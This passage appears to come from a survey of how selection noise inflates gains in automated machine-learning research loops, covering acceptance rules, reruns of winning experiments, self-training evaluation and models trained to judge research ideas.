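*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes replacing greedy acceptance with a sequential test, which goes through questions one at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough. The test works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. It skips questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. On every other question it bets half the current stake on the new version, so the stake rises by 50% if the new version is right and falls by 50% if the old one is. The loop accepts the change if the stake reaches 20.

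If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however long the test runs, so the test can stop early without raising the error rate. But the guarantee covers only one candidate at a time, so false acceptances can still add up over a long run. It also doesn't cover candidates that depend on earlier results from the same questions. ZayxShawn relies on experiments to show that the test works in a complete loop.

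These experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, reusing 40 questions to decide which changes to accept and 120 separate questions to check the accepted changes. In one set of runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it improved scores greatly. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run. Of these, 30 to 42 percent did not improve scores on the separate questions, and 10 to 33 percent did harm. PACE accepted only the correct change in each run. Both rules gained 57 points with the 1.5B model. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and greedy acceptance gained 54, but greedy results varied so much across the five seeds that this difference could be chance. An ordinary paired test on a fixed number of questions did as well as PACE.

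In a second set of runs there was no large gain to find, and the models' answers were partly random, which made the scores noisier. Greedy acceptance kept between 13 and 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them did not improve the system. Accuracy fell by 4.9 points for the smallest model and by 3.1 points for the next, though the second drop is uncertain. It did not fall for the largest model. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

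Hu and Tang tested three other rules in their pre-registered study. The first was a fixed-level significance test. The second, select-then-confirm, chooses the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The third is the calibrated threshold derived from shrinkage, with a prior from earlier pilot runs and an allowance for the errors that rewrites share. With 16 selection questions, the 32 runs of each rule came out as follows:

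| Acceptance rule | Changes accepted | Harmful changes among them | Average held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | 69 | 19 | 7.1 |
| Significance test at 5% | 3 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 31 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Calibrated threshold | 50 | 15 | 5.0 |

None of the three methods beat greedy acceptance overall. The calibrated threshold ended 2.1 points lower, with a 95% interval from 4.3 lower to 0.1 higher, so any average benefit in these four settings was probably tiny. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, with a standard error of 1.2. The significance test avoided harmful changes by accepting almost nothing, so it missed most of the available gain on TREC.

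The calibrated threshold did work for single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, greedy decisions lowered held-out accuracy by an average of 0.47 points, while decisions made with the calibrated threshold raised it by an average of 0.28. The advantage may have disappeared in complete runs because lock-in already made greedy acceptance stricter. An inaccurate prior probably contributed too. On GSM8K, where the prior came from a single pilot run, the calibrated threshold did significantly worse than greedy acceptance.

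ZayxShawn judges a rule mainly by the changes it lets through, while Hu and Tang judge it mainly by the accuracy of the final program. The studies agree on the first measure. Greedy acceptance let through many false improvements in both, and strict tests stopped nearly all of them. Hu and Tang also did 30 exploratory runs with a betting test like PACE, with stakes that adapt to earlier results. It accepted eight changes, none of them harmful.

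Whether this leads to a better program depends on how much the available changes can improve it. In ZayxShawn's first set of runs, a single change was worth more than 50 points, and even a strict test accepts a change that large quickly. In the second set, rejecting everything was nearly the best policy. TREC falls between these cases, with several real but smaller improvements. With 16 questions, Hu and Tang's betting test accepted none of them, because 16 questions are too few for its stake to reach 20. In one TREC setting it therefore gained nothing, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8 points. With 64 questions in the same setting, it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance. ZayxShawn found the same trade-off when removing the harmful instruction was worth only about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points, and greedy acceptance gained all 18.

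The loops in both studies reused their questions, so reuse doesn't explain the different conclusions. The studies conflict on how much damage greedy acceptance does when there is little to gain. Hu and Tang saw an average loss of 5.4 points in one group of exploratory runs on Banking77, but 0.6 points, with a standard error of 0.7, in the pre-registered runs. They didn't test models as small as 0.5B or randomly sampled answers, so ZayxShawn's result may still hold under those conditions, though it rests on only three seeds.

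For someone who wants to train on the record of accepted changes, the choice of rule also involves a trade-off between the quality and number of examples. More than a quarter of the 69 changes that the greedy loops accepted did harm. The significance test left only three examples from 32 runs, too few to learn from.

### Checking a loop with unused questions

If the loop's own score can't be trusted, a small audit can replace it as a measure of progress. Hu and Tang compared several ways of estimating how much the final instruction had improved on the first. The table gives the average error and, after the slash, the typical size of a single error, both in points:

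| Estimate of the gain | Loops with 16 selection questions | Loops with 256 selection questions |
|---|---|---|
| Loop's own score | +10.8 / 15.5 | +1.8 / 4.7 |
| Own score after shrinkage | +0.7 / 10.7 | −1.4 / 5.3 |
| 16 unused questions | 0.0 / 10.7 | +0.1 / 12.3 |
| 64 unused questions | 0.0 / 5.7 | 0.0 / 6.7 |
| 128 unused questions | −0.1 / 4.4 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

The 64-question audit is right on average, but its typical error of about 6 points is as large as the average true gain in the 16-question loops. One audit is enough to detect that a claimed gain of 30 points is false, but detecting whether an instruction has improved by 3 points would take a few hundred questions. In loops that already used 256 questions for selection, the audit was typically less accurate than the loop's own score, because its greater noise outweighed the small bias it removed.

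Shrinkage needed no extra questions and removed most of the bias on average, but not within each setting. With greedy acceptance, the corrected estimates ranged from 8.5 points too low to 5.8 points too high. Shrinkage reduced the large, real gains on TREC too much and the false gains on Banking77 and GSM8K too little. Part of the false gains came from an error that all candidates shared, which shrinkage can't remove.

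A 6-point error is a serious problem for a developer deciding whether to adopt one program, but less so for training a judge. If a hundred loops each have an independent audit, their average gain will have a standard error of about 0.6 points. Averaging the loops' own scores would not reduce the 10.8-point bias, however many loops were included.

### Finalists that improved on fresh seeds

Selected results don't always fall when researchers repeat them. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) looked for extra rewards that would help a reinforcement-learning agent solve puzzles in a simple grid world. Each candidate was a set of twelve numbers that determined how much reward the agent got for seeing something new, picking up or dropping an object, or opening a door. One search used CMA-ES, which concentrates on the region where earlier candidates did well, and another drew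 candidates at random.

Each search tried 120 candidates, training agents with three seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then retrained the top three from each search with ten new seeds per task. The scores measure how quickly and reliably the agents learned, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Search method | Original scores | Scores on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707, 0.692, 0.676 | 0.587, 0.596, 0.497 |
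| Random search | 0.610, 0.584, 0.510 | 0.632, 0.626, 0.619 |

All three CMA-ES finalists fell, as the winner's curse predicts, but all three random-search finalists rose and now ranked above every CMA-ES finalist. The winner's curse alone can't explain this, because the random-search finalists were also the best of 120 noisy results and should have fallen on average. Metoyer notes that the two groups were retrained on different seeds, so the random-search group may have had easier ones, but tested neither explanation.

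A later result fits the idea of luck in the seeds. Metoyer evaluated the best finalist of each search again, using the same twenty new seeds for both. Averaged over the two original tasks, the CMA-ES finalist scored 0.593, almost the same as on its first set of new seeds. The random-search finalist scored 0.581, below both its original 0.610 and the 0.632 from its first set of new seeds. The earlier rise from 0.610 to 0.632 may have been partly a winner's curse, since Metoyer had picked this finalist as the best of the three retrained ones. The two rewards did not differ significantly on either task.

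The selection model may also explain why the CMA-ES scores fell further. Random search produces very different candidates, many of them nearly useless, so much of the variation in their scores is real. CMA-ES concentrates on promising candidates, which become more alike as the search proceeds. More of their ranking would then be due to luck, making the scores less reliable among the candidates that produced the winners. With three finalists per method, the data are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it. They also show that results from a single set of fresh seeds can be misleading, especially if the groups being compared don't use the same seeds.

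### When the loop trains the model itself

Most of these loops select a text, a program or a few numbers without changing the language model's weights. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied self-training, which does change them. Qwen3-8B solved maths problems, and a filter kept the solutions with the correct answer, or with the answer most of its attempts agreed on. The model then trained on those solutions, for three rounds in all. As a control, Xu and colleagues ran the same evaluations on an untrained copy, so any change in its results had to be noise.

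When Xu and colleagues tested the untrained copy twice on 200 problems, with one answer to each, it seemed to have learned 6 and forgotten 9. They also gave it another 128 attempts at each of 25 competition problems that it had failed to solve in its first 128. It solved 7, which a common measure of self-improvement would count as new abilities. This is regression to the mean, because choosing problems with a score of zero selects for bad luck. The self-trained models scored between 17 and 36 percent on this measure, within the range that the untrained model produced by itself.

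Requiring two correct answers eliminated the false discoveries in that comparison, since each of the 7 problems had only one correct answer in 128 attempts. But Xu and colleagues had eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, and across all 110 ordered pairs of these, the stricter rule still counted 5.8 percent of unsolved problems as newly learned. Someone who sets a replication threshold by looking at one pair of runs can be misled by the noise in that pair.

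Their replacement combines all eleven evaluations into one baseline and tests each problem against it, correcting for the number of tests. It found no change in any untrained evaluation left out of the baseline, but it did detect learning. After training on solutions from a stronger model, the model improved on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems it had almost never solved, compared with at most 2 after any of the three forms of self-training. Both kinds of training also made the model worse at many problems it had been able to solve, about ten times as many as noise could explain.

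Even this study trained a model to solve maths problems rather than to judge research ideas. A filter can check most maths answers exactly, whereas a judge would have to learn from noisy gains. The other experiments show that such gains can be badly inflated when a loop selects on a small set of questions, but they don't show how much of that inflation a judge would learn from thousands of accepted and rejected changes.

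## What happens when the winners of automated research are run again

Researchers can rerun a winning experiment with a new seed, new test data or a newly written program, and each change tests for a different kind of luck. In most reports of automated research that include reruns, only the seed changes. In one audit, language models also wrote new programs for the winning idea, using only its description.

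### The winning program and the idea behind it

Ning and colleagues studied small classification problems on tables of data, with a standard method based on decision trees as the baseline. Each idea for improving the baseline, such as stopping training early or dropping uninformative columns, had a fixed written description that left the remaining choices to the programmer. Language models made 3,048 attempts to implement such descriptions on 31 tasks.

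On 18 of these tasks, Ning and colleagues compared the winners with fresh implementations. A model wrote five programs for each of four ideas. The idea with the highest average score won, and its best program became the selected code. The model also wrote twelve new programs for each idea, and old and new programs then ran on data that had played no part in the selection. One version of the experiment allowed the model only four calls per program, while the other gave a coding agent a longer session to read and edit files. The average gains over the baseline, in points of accuracy, were:

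| What ran | Four calls | Agent session |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program, on the data used to select it | about 0.7 | about 1.5 |
| Selected program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| New programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The first drop comes from changing the data, which also slightly changed the amount used for training. The second drop, from changing the program, was 0.38 points with four calls (95% interval 0.08 to 0.82) and 0.45 points with agent sessions (0.05 to 1.12).

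A bigger test set would not remove the second drop, because some programs are better than others written for the same idea. Programs that beat others for the same idea on one part of the data tended to do so on the other part too, with correlations of 0.59 and 0.68. So with four calls, a developer who reuses the winning program can expect a gain of about 0.48 points, but one who asks for a new implementation of its idea can expect only 0.10. A judge that reads descriptions of ideas needs to learn the gain from a new implementation, as does a proposer trained by reinforcement learning on executed ideas.

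Failed programs account for part of the gap. Ning and colleagues counted a crash or a timeout as a loss of a tenth of the baseline's accuracy, and a new program is more likely to fail than one that has already run well. Among programs that ran and that a model judged faithful to the description, the gap was 0.29 points with four calls (0.03 to 0.75) and 0.33 points with agent sessions (−0.05 to 1.00).

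The averages also depend on a few tasks where it made a large difference who wrote the program. On most tasks it made little difference, and the median gap was only 0.03 points with four calls and 0.02 with agent sessions. Among the faithful programs from agent sessions, a single task contributed 97% of the total, and without it the average falls from 0.33 to 0.01. When failures are included, the average depends less on any single task. It stays at or above 0.20 points with four calls and 0.14 with agent sessions whichever task is left out. A shrinkage formula fitted to the other tasks could not reliably predict the gap on a given task. With four calls, its typical error was 0.28 points, about as large as the average gap.

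Ning and colleagues planned this comparison before they saw the new results, but as a secondary one. Their four primary tests were of whether some ways of combining scores pick better ideas than others. For each version of the experiment, they compared the best of three programs with the average of three, and a single program with the average of five. They found no significant difference in any test (p ≥ 0.56 after correction for multiple testing). Extra programs may still help. With agent sessions, choosing on a single program lost an estimated 0.14 points compared with choosing on five, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.31. Every method chose equally well on 7 of the 18 tasks with four calls and on 10 with agent sessions, so only the remaining tasks could reveal a difference.

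Even averaging five programs often selected an idea that was worse than the baseline in its new implementations. This happened on 6 of the 18 tasks with four calls and on 4 with agent sessions. Allowing the selection to keep the baseline halved these errors, to 3 and 2 tasks respectively, but also rejected a useful idea on 5 and 3 tasks.

### New seeds or new programs?

Rerunning the programs with new seeds would have revealed little of this variation. Ning and colleagues tried three seeds, and between 69 and 83 percent of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three, whereas programs for the same idea typically differed by about one percentage point. Some of that difference is luck in which questions were on the test. In one typical case, twelve programs scored between 86.25 and 87.50 percent on 160 questions, so the best and worst were two questions apart.

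If a laboratory writes J programs for an idea and runs each with K seeds, the variance of the idea's average score is

σ_M²/J + σ_R²/(JK)

where σ_M² is the variance between programs and σ_R² the variance between seeds. Ning and colleagues' figures imply that, with four calls, the variance between programs was about 6.5 times the variance between seeds. Running one program with ten seeds would then reduce the variance by only 12 percent compared with a single run. Running ten programs once each would reduce it by 90 percent.

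The best plan also depends on how the resources needed to write a program compare with those needed to run it. Ning and colleagues calculate that running each program with a second seed is worthwhile only when writing and checking a program takes about 13 times the resources of running it once, or 9.5 times with agent sessions. In their experiments, the ratios were 2.6 and 3.7. When an experiment trains a large network for hours, writing the code takes few resources by comparison, so by their formula a new program for every run is almost always better. This applies when the goal is to learn whether an idea works, but a developer who plans to use one particular program should rerun that program.

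The ratio of 6.5 may not hold for neural networks, whose scores usually vary more with the seed than those of decision trees do.

### Eleven winners on five seeds

Federated learning trains one model on data held by several hospitals or devices without collecting the data in one place. In *Auto-FL-Research*, Roth, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent eleven federated learning tasks and let it try 100 changes on each. They then ran every winner and its baseline with five seeds.

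Nine of the eleven winners still beat their baselines. The other two lost their lead. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the winner ended 0.001 below the baseline, and the other loss was on TCGA-BRCA, which concerns breast cancer survival. The table shows how far four of the search scores fell, including the winning score from a separate control search on Camelyon16, a set of tissue slides. The tasks use different measures, but higher is better in all of them.

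| Task | Best score in the search | Winner's average over five seeds | Baseline's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| IXI (brain scans) | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.791 |
| Camelyon16, main search | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.586 |
| Camelyon16, control search | 0.834 | 0.738 | 0.586 |
| TCGA-BRCA | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.807 |

The selection model explains much of the difference between IXI and TCGA-BRCA. On IXI, the baseline's scores varied by only 0.0005 across seeds, so the winner's lead of 0.198 can't be luck. On TCGA-BRCA, the variation was 0.009 for the baseline and 0.025 for the winner. If these figures are standard deviations, the best of 100 equally good changes would lead by between 0.02 and 0.06 by luck alone, and the actual lead of 0.036 is within that range. By contrast, on a task of predicting text in Reddit posts, the winner's gain was only 0.004, but it held up across seeds.

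The five-seed averages may still include some of the original luck. The repeats on IXI used seeds 42 to 46, and the control search on Camelyon16 got its 0.834 result with seed 42. If the Camelyon16 repeats used the same five seeds, the lucky run makes up a fifth of the average, and the other four runs averaged about 0.71.

The repeats also used the same evaluation data as the search, so they couldn't show whether a change helped only on those data. To check this on two tasks, Roth and colleagues selected a winner on one part of the evaluation data and tested it on the rest. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the winner kept a gain of 0.030. On a heart disease task, the winner failed on the held-out part, although the main search's winner on that task had gained 0.074 over five seeds.

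Even when a gain is real, the explanation for it may be wrong. On Camelyon16, the main search improved greatly after the agent read the literature and adopted a published network design, which made the design look responsible. But a control candidate that kept the original design and used no literature averaged 0.794 over five seeds, better than the winner's 0.749. On Sent140, a language task, ordinary tuning of existing settings reproduced the agent's whole gain. The Camelyon16 improvement survived new seeds, but a judge trained on the agent's own account of it could still learn to favour the published design.

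Rerunning the winner takes little compute compared with the search. After a search of a hundred runs, running the winner and the baseline five times each adds ten more. Finding out which part of the winner was responsible for any improvement takes further experiments.

### Requiring a gain of two standard deviations

In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built reruns into their system. Their agent tunes the training of small neural networks that steer a spacecraft. In one problem the craft must meet a target, and in the other it must dock without entering a forbidden zone around the target. The agent can search on single runs, but a finding counts as a result only after it passes a check on new seeds.

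The check first runs a fixed baseline with ten seeds and uses the standard deviation of its scores, σ, as the measure of noise. It then reruns the search's leading candidates with new seeds. A candidate passes if its average beats the baseline's by at least 2σ and every run meets the safety requirements.

Both searches produced a candidate that passed easily. In the first problem, the average final distance from the target fell from 4.04 to 0.101 metres, a gain of 15σ. In the second, a docking score (lower is better) fell from 8.45 to 0.38, a gain of 5.2σ. The best single runs had reached 0.094 and 0.33.

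In each case, though, the reruns changed which candidate came first. The docking candidate with the best single run, at 0.33, averaged 0.61 on ten new seeds, and its results varied widely. It was replaced by a larger network that had scored worse in the search but averaged 0.38 with much less variation. A judge trained on the original scores would have learned to rank the smaller network higher.

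The rule is stricter than "two standard deviations" suggests, because σ describes a single run and the comparison uses averages of ten. If both versions are equally noisy, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.45σ. A gain of 2σ is about 4.5 standard errors, so a useless change would almost never pass, but a real improvement of 1σ would pass only about 1% of the time. A rule this strict suits a search that starts from a weak baseline, where large gains are possible, but it would reject nearly all the ideas in the twenty-idea example.

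The rule is also little help in choosing between two good candidates. The baseline's docking scores had a standard deviation of 1.55, compared with 0.07 for the final winner. The difference between 0.61 and 0.38 is only 0.15 of the baseline's standard deviation, although the reruns showed that it mattered.

Jain and Linares also undid the agent's changes one at a time to see which ones the gain depended on. In the docking problem, it depended only on using more demonstrations and training for longer. The learning rate also seemed important until they measured the noise with more seeds. In the other problem, four changes had no clear effect when undone individually, but undoing all four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. So even when a winning program has passed a demanding test as a whole, the list of its changes is a poor guide to which ideas are good.

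### When one run decides

Many systems accept a change after a single run. In autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for about five minutes, and keeps the edit if error on validation data falls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to an unambiguous signal, because the error either fell or it didn't. The edit may not have caused the fall, however, because error also varies with the random seed. *AutoScientists* reports reruns of five configurations on this task, with a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0007 bits per byte, the unit of error.

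Its own team of agents uses a stricter rule. It accepts a change immediately if the gain is more than two noise standard deviations. If the gain is positive but smaller, another agent run with a second seed must also beat the current version. The system estimates the noise from these pairs of runs, so it spends no experiments on measuring it. Assuming that the current version's recorded score is accurate, the chances of acceptance are:

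| True effect of the change | One run decides | Small gains need a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one standard deviation | 16% | 3% |
| No effect | 50% | 26% |
| Gain of one standard deviation | 84% | 73% |

The second run removes most of the harmful changes and a modest share of the good ones. But a quarter of the useless changes still pass, so the accepted changes would make noisy training labels.

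One long search started from a program with an error of 0.9777, tried 93 changes, accepted seven and ended at 0.9730. The total improvement of 0.0047 is nearly seven standard deviations. If all 93 changes were useless, the best single run would be only about 2.5 standard deviations better than the start, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. But the average accepted step was only about one standard deviation, so we can't tell from the record whether each of the seven changes helped. The list includes a "noise-floor recalibration" of the starting program, which appears to be only a new measurement.

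In the same comparison, the single-agent autoresearch loop made 100 attempts from the same start, and none improved on it. The start was the best result of 50 earlier experiments, so its score may have been somewhat lucky and hard to beat. Hu and Tang avoided this problem in one of their experiments with loops that rewrite instructions by choosing the starting version in advance instead of taking the one with the best held-out score.

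*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes a slower search that also accepts a change after one experiment. Over ten weeks, a single agent tried about a hundred changes to an image-recognition network. One early change produced roughly 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Luck is unlikely to explain a gain that large, but it more plausibly explains some of the many small gains that followed.

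The agent in that study also preferred small, safe changes. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute this mainly to the keep-or-discard rule, which rewards only immediate improvement, and partly to caution after bold ideas had failed, which resembles the hot stove effect. They also found that choices made on small problems could transfer poorly to larger ones, which repeating the small experiment with new seeds would not have revealed.

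Searches tend to depend more on luck as they go on, because the gains get smaller but the noise may not. *Rehearse* (2026) analysed the logs of another research system, AutoSOTA. In the first two rounds, 70% of the agent's changes improved the score, by an average of 3.6% when they worked. From the sixth round on, 43% improved it, by an average of 0.3%. If late changes had no effect, about half would still appear to help, so the late successes need reruns much more than the early ones. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes runs in which almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline. In one of them, a check outside the agent's control prevented it from stopping at such a candidate.

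### Running the whole search again

Rerunning a winner tests that winner, but not whether the agent would find an equally good one if it repeated the search. *Rehearse* ran the same ordinary search loop five times on each of two problems, with 100 experiments per run. On CIFAR-10, the final improvement ranged from 1.7 to 2.4 points. On ETTh1, a forecasting benchmark, the reduction in error ranged from 31% to 60%.

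This variation can mislead anyone who compares research agents. A modified loop reduced the error on ETTh1 by 54% on average, compared with 40% for the ordinary one. But on one of the five seeds, the ordinary loop reduced it by 60% and the modified loop by only 50%, so anyone who ran only that seed would have reached the opposite conclusion. Jain and Linares draw the same lesson from MLE-bench, a benchmark that compares AI agents with people in data-science competitions, where results vary so much that agents need testing over many seeds. However, they ran each search in their own study only once, so their results don't show how often their agent would succeed.

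The comparison in *AutoScientists* between its team and autoresearch has a similar weakness. After 50 experiments starting from the original program, the team had reached an error of 0.9777 and the single agent 0.9790. The difference of 0.0013 is just under two standard deviations of seed noise, so the team's own acceptance rule would require another run to confirm it. Repeating both searches from the start would also introduce variation beyond seed noise.

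Another result in the same paper is more convincing because each system ran three independent searches. The agents tried to improve Kermut, a program that predicts how mutations affect proteins. The team's three searches differed little, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.838 with the measured effects on data about how the coronavirus spike protein binds to human cells. The three single-agent searches averaged 0.809.

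The team's best program was then tested on new problems. It had raised the correlation from 0.747 to 0.840 on the data used in the search. Without further changes, it raised the average correlation across a benchmark of 217 protein datasets from 0.657 to 0.700. This gain was less than half as large, and luck probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The agents had developed their changes on a single dataset, and a change that helps there may help less on others. The smaller gain is the better label for training a judge, because it describes how well the method works in general.

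### How often winners fade

Two of the eleven winners (18%) in Roth and colleagues' study faded when run again. The eleven tasks were not a random sample of automated research, and even if they had been, the 95% interval would run from 2% to 52%. Many of the tasks started from baselines that left room for large gains, so a laboratory trying to improve an already well-tuned program would probably see a larger share of its winners fade.

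The other studies count different things, so combining their results into one failure rate would be meaningless. Both of Jain and Linares' searches produced a gain that held up when rerun, but in neither search did the best single run come from the best candidate. Ning and colleagues found that when a model wrote new programs, most of the selected gain disappeared on average, although the typical task showed almost no loss.

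Researchers who publish reruns may run more careful searches than those who don't, which would make unreported winners less reliable than reported ones. They may also be more willing to publish when their winners hold up, which would make the published record look better than the full set of reruns. Case reports can't correct for either effect, so the share of winners that would fade in systems without reported reruns remains unknown.

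A developer who wants to train a judge on an automated research system's logs can't use these studies to decide how much to discount that system's winning results, but can estimate this by rerunning some of them. If about 20% of the winners don't hold up, rerunning a random sample of about 60 would estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. The developer would also have to rerun a sample of the losers to learn what the system wrongly rejected.

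## Models trained to judge research ideas by their measured results

Rerunning experiments can show which winning results were lucky, but most archives of machine-learning results contain no reruns. Researchers have nonetheless begun to train models on these archives to judge research ideas, and to reward models that propose ideas based on the results of single experiments. The judging models do well on held-out results, but those results went through much the same selection as the training data. A high score may therefore mean either that a model has learned what works or that it has only learned what gets published.

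### Votes across benchmarks

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of ideas from the results tables of papers at leading AI conferences. Both ideas in a pair come from the same paper, because differences between papers' results often reflect different settings as well as different ideas. They labeled the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585. Each test pair has at least one idea published after the base model's training data ended.

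Voting removes some of the noise. If each of three benchmarks favours the truly better idea 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But all three scores may come from the same trained network, and then one lucky seed can swing several votes at once. Voting also ignores the size of each win, so an idea that gains 0.1 points on two benchmarks and loses 10 on the third still gets the favourable label. Wen and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between seeds, so we can't tell how many labels a rerun would reverse.

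The language model that extracted results from the papers added more noise by sometimes treating a measure as higher-is-better when lower was better. Human annotators corrected the test set and then rechecked samples of 400 pairs in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. Nobody checked the training pairs this way, so the training labels are probably noisier than the test labels.

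After training, GPT-4.1 picked the labelled winner in 77% of the test pairs, up from about 52%. The model had access to summaries of earlier papers, and an answer counted as correct only if it chose the same idea when the order of the two was swapped. The older GPT-3.5-turbo improved only from 45.0% to 53.7% with the same training data, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the data contain no trivial shortcut.

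Wen and colleagues also compared the judge with 25 researchers on 45 difficult pairs about language models. The judge got 64.4% right, and a majority vote of five experts per pair got 48.9%, a difference of seven pairs. Using only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60.0%. This baseline is also subject to the winner's curse, because the best experts were picked by their scores on the same pairs. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing independently would average 69%. Experts who tend to agree with one another would gain less from this selection, but the 60% is still no evidence that any of them could predict results.

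### The test on unpublished projects

Published papers leave out most failures, so results that nobody selected for publication make a better test. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Each spent about 103 hours carrying out one idea written by either an expert or a language model. Wen and colleagues took 35 ideas from this work and used their judge to predict whether each would beat its baseline. Excluding two ties, the judge was right on 21 of 33 ideas, or 63.6%.

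With only 33 pairs, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 78%, which includes both the 50% expected from random guessing and the 77% from the main test. Random guessing would get at least 21 of the 33 right about 8% of the time. Even 50% may be the wrong comparison, because every pair sets a new idea against its baseline. If most new ideas failed, a judge that always picked the baseline would beat 50% without any insight into the ideas.

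These labels are noisy too, because one researcher implemented each idea once, and another competent researcher might have got a different result. If single executions identified the better idea only 75% of the time, even a perfect judge would average 75%. So the drop from 77% to 63.6% could come from noisier labels, the change of subject (all the projects were about prompting), the loss of patterns that publication creates, or chance.

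The same projects show why developers want to train on results. Before execution, expert reviewers rated the language model's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After execution, the model's ideas fell to 4.1 and the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The reviewers had overrated the model's ideas, and the fall doesn't come from executing only the top-rated ones, because Si, Hashimoto and Yang assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics.

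### Pairs from public leaderboards

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan) uses a larger dataset, built from Papers with Code, a website that listed the best results on each benchmark until it closed. The dataset has 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 language processing leaderboards, 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. The label for each pair is the idea that scored higher on that leaderboard.

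Mule and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to 77.1% accuracy with supervised training on the labels alone. A second version, which first learned to write out its reasoning and then received a reward for each correct answer, reached 71.35%. GPT-5, without any training on these pairs, got 61.1%. They used the same strict rule, which requires a correct answer in both orders, so a model that guesses afresh each time would score 25%.

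They also sorted the pairs into difficulty tiers with score gaps of about 1, 2 or 3σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the entries' scores on a given leaderboard. Because σ is calculated across different entries, it doesn't measure how much one entry's score would change if somebody ran it again.

Two pairs of ideas whose scores differ by one standard deviation of their leaderboard go into the same tier, even if one pair's label is much less reliable. Suppose the entries on one leaderboard have a standard deviation of 10 points and rerunning an entry typically changes its score by 1 point. A rerun would almost never reverse a 10-point gap. On another leaderboard, where every entry builds on the same strong model, the standard deviation might be 0.5 points and a rerun might typically change a score by 0.4. With a gap of 0.5 points, the idea labeled better would be truly better only about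 70% of the time.

Under the normal selection model, the chance that a label is right depends on the gap and on the reliability of the scores. The last column gives the accuracy of the judge with supervised training:

| Gap between entries | Label right, reliability 0.2 | Label right, reliability 0.5 | Label right, reliability 0.9 | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 64% | 76% | 98% | 70.9% |
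| 2σ | 76% | 92% | over 99% | 85.6% |
| 3σ | 86% | 98% | over 99% | 84.6% |

Wrong labels limit how high a judge can score, so the 70.9% on the closest pairs implies a reliability of at least about 0.38, unless the judge also predicts errors that the training and test labels share. Many leaderboards cover years of progress, so their reliability may well be much higher.

Leaderboard entries are also selected results, because researchers tend to submit the version that scored best and have little reason to submit one that loses to last year's entry. Entries from different papers can also differ in computing power and tuning, which is why Wen and colleagues did not pair ideas across papers. Mule and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset may inherit noise from the leaderboards.

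### What a high score can mean

Large gaps between ideas may explain part of both judges' accuracy. In the twenty-idea example, label noise limits any judge to 65%. For a judge to reach 77% on random pairs with single scores, those scores would need a reliability of at least 0.56. The published pairs probably differ by more than the ideas a laboratory would compare in one batch. Mule and colleagues also left out every pair closer than 0.8σ. If leaderboard scores follow a bell curve, that removes about 43% of all pairs, including those where a laboratory would most want advice.

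A second test set of 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, kept the close pairs. On this set, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 45.7% for the judge with supervised training and from 61.1% to 46.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 had not trained on the leaderboard pairs, so its drop suggests that the new test was harder, whether because of close pairs or unfamiliar subjects. But the trained judge lost its whole 16-point lead over GPT-5, so at least that part of its skill seems tied to language-processing leaderboards.

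How Mule and colleagues split their data may explain some of this. They put different ideas in the training and test sets but drew both from the same leaderboards, so the judge could be trained and tested on entries from the same benchmark. It could learn real facts about the task this way, but it could also learn which kinds of ideas happen to score well on that benchmark's fixed questions. Mistaking that pattern for a sign of a good idea would raise the judge's test score.

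The best evidence that the judge learned something general comes from a test on pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected by a different method. Without further training, one of Mule and colleagues' models got 67.5% of 1,750 pairs right, and the one that had only supervised training got 63.4%. The 67.5% is the highest score among five trained versions of Qwen3-8B, but with so many pairs, choosing the best of five could inflate it by only a point or so. Luck in individual experiments can't explain this result, because the noise in one set of papers is unrelated to the noise in another.

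Both datasets come from published work, though, and may share its biases. If no new method in a field were really better than its baseline, half of the new methods would still win their comparison by luck. If only those were published, a judge that learned to recognize the new method in each pair would score 100% on held-out papers, but only 50% if someone reran the experiments. Splitting the papers by date or topic wouldn't reveal the problem, because every paper passed the same filter.

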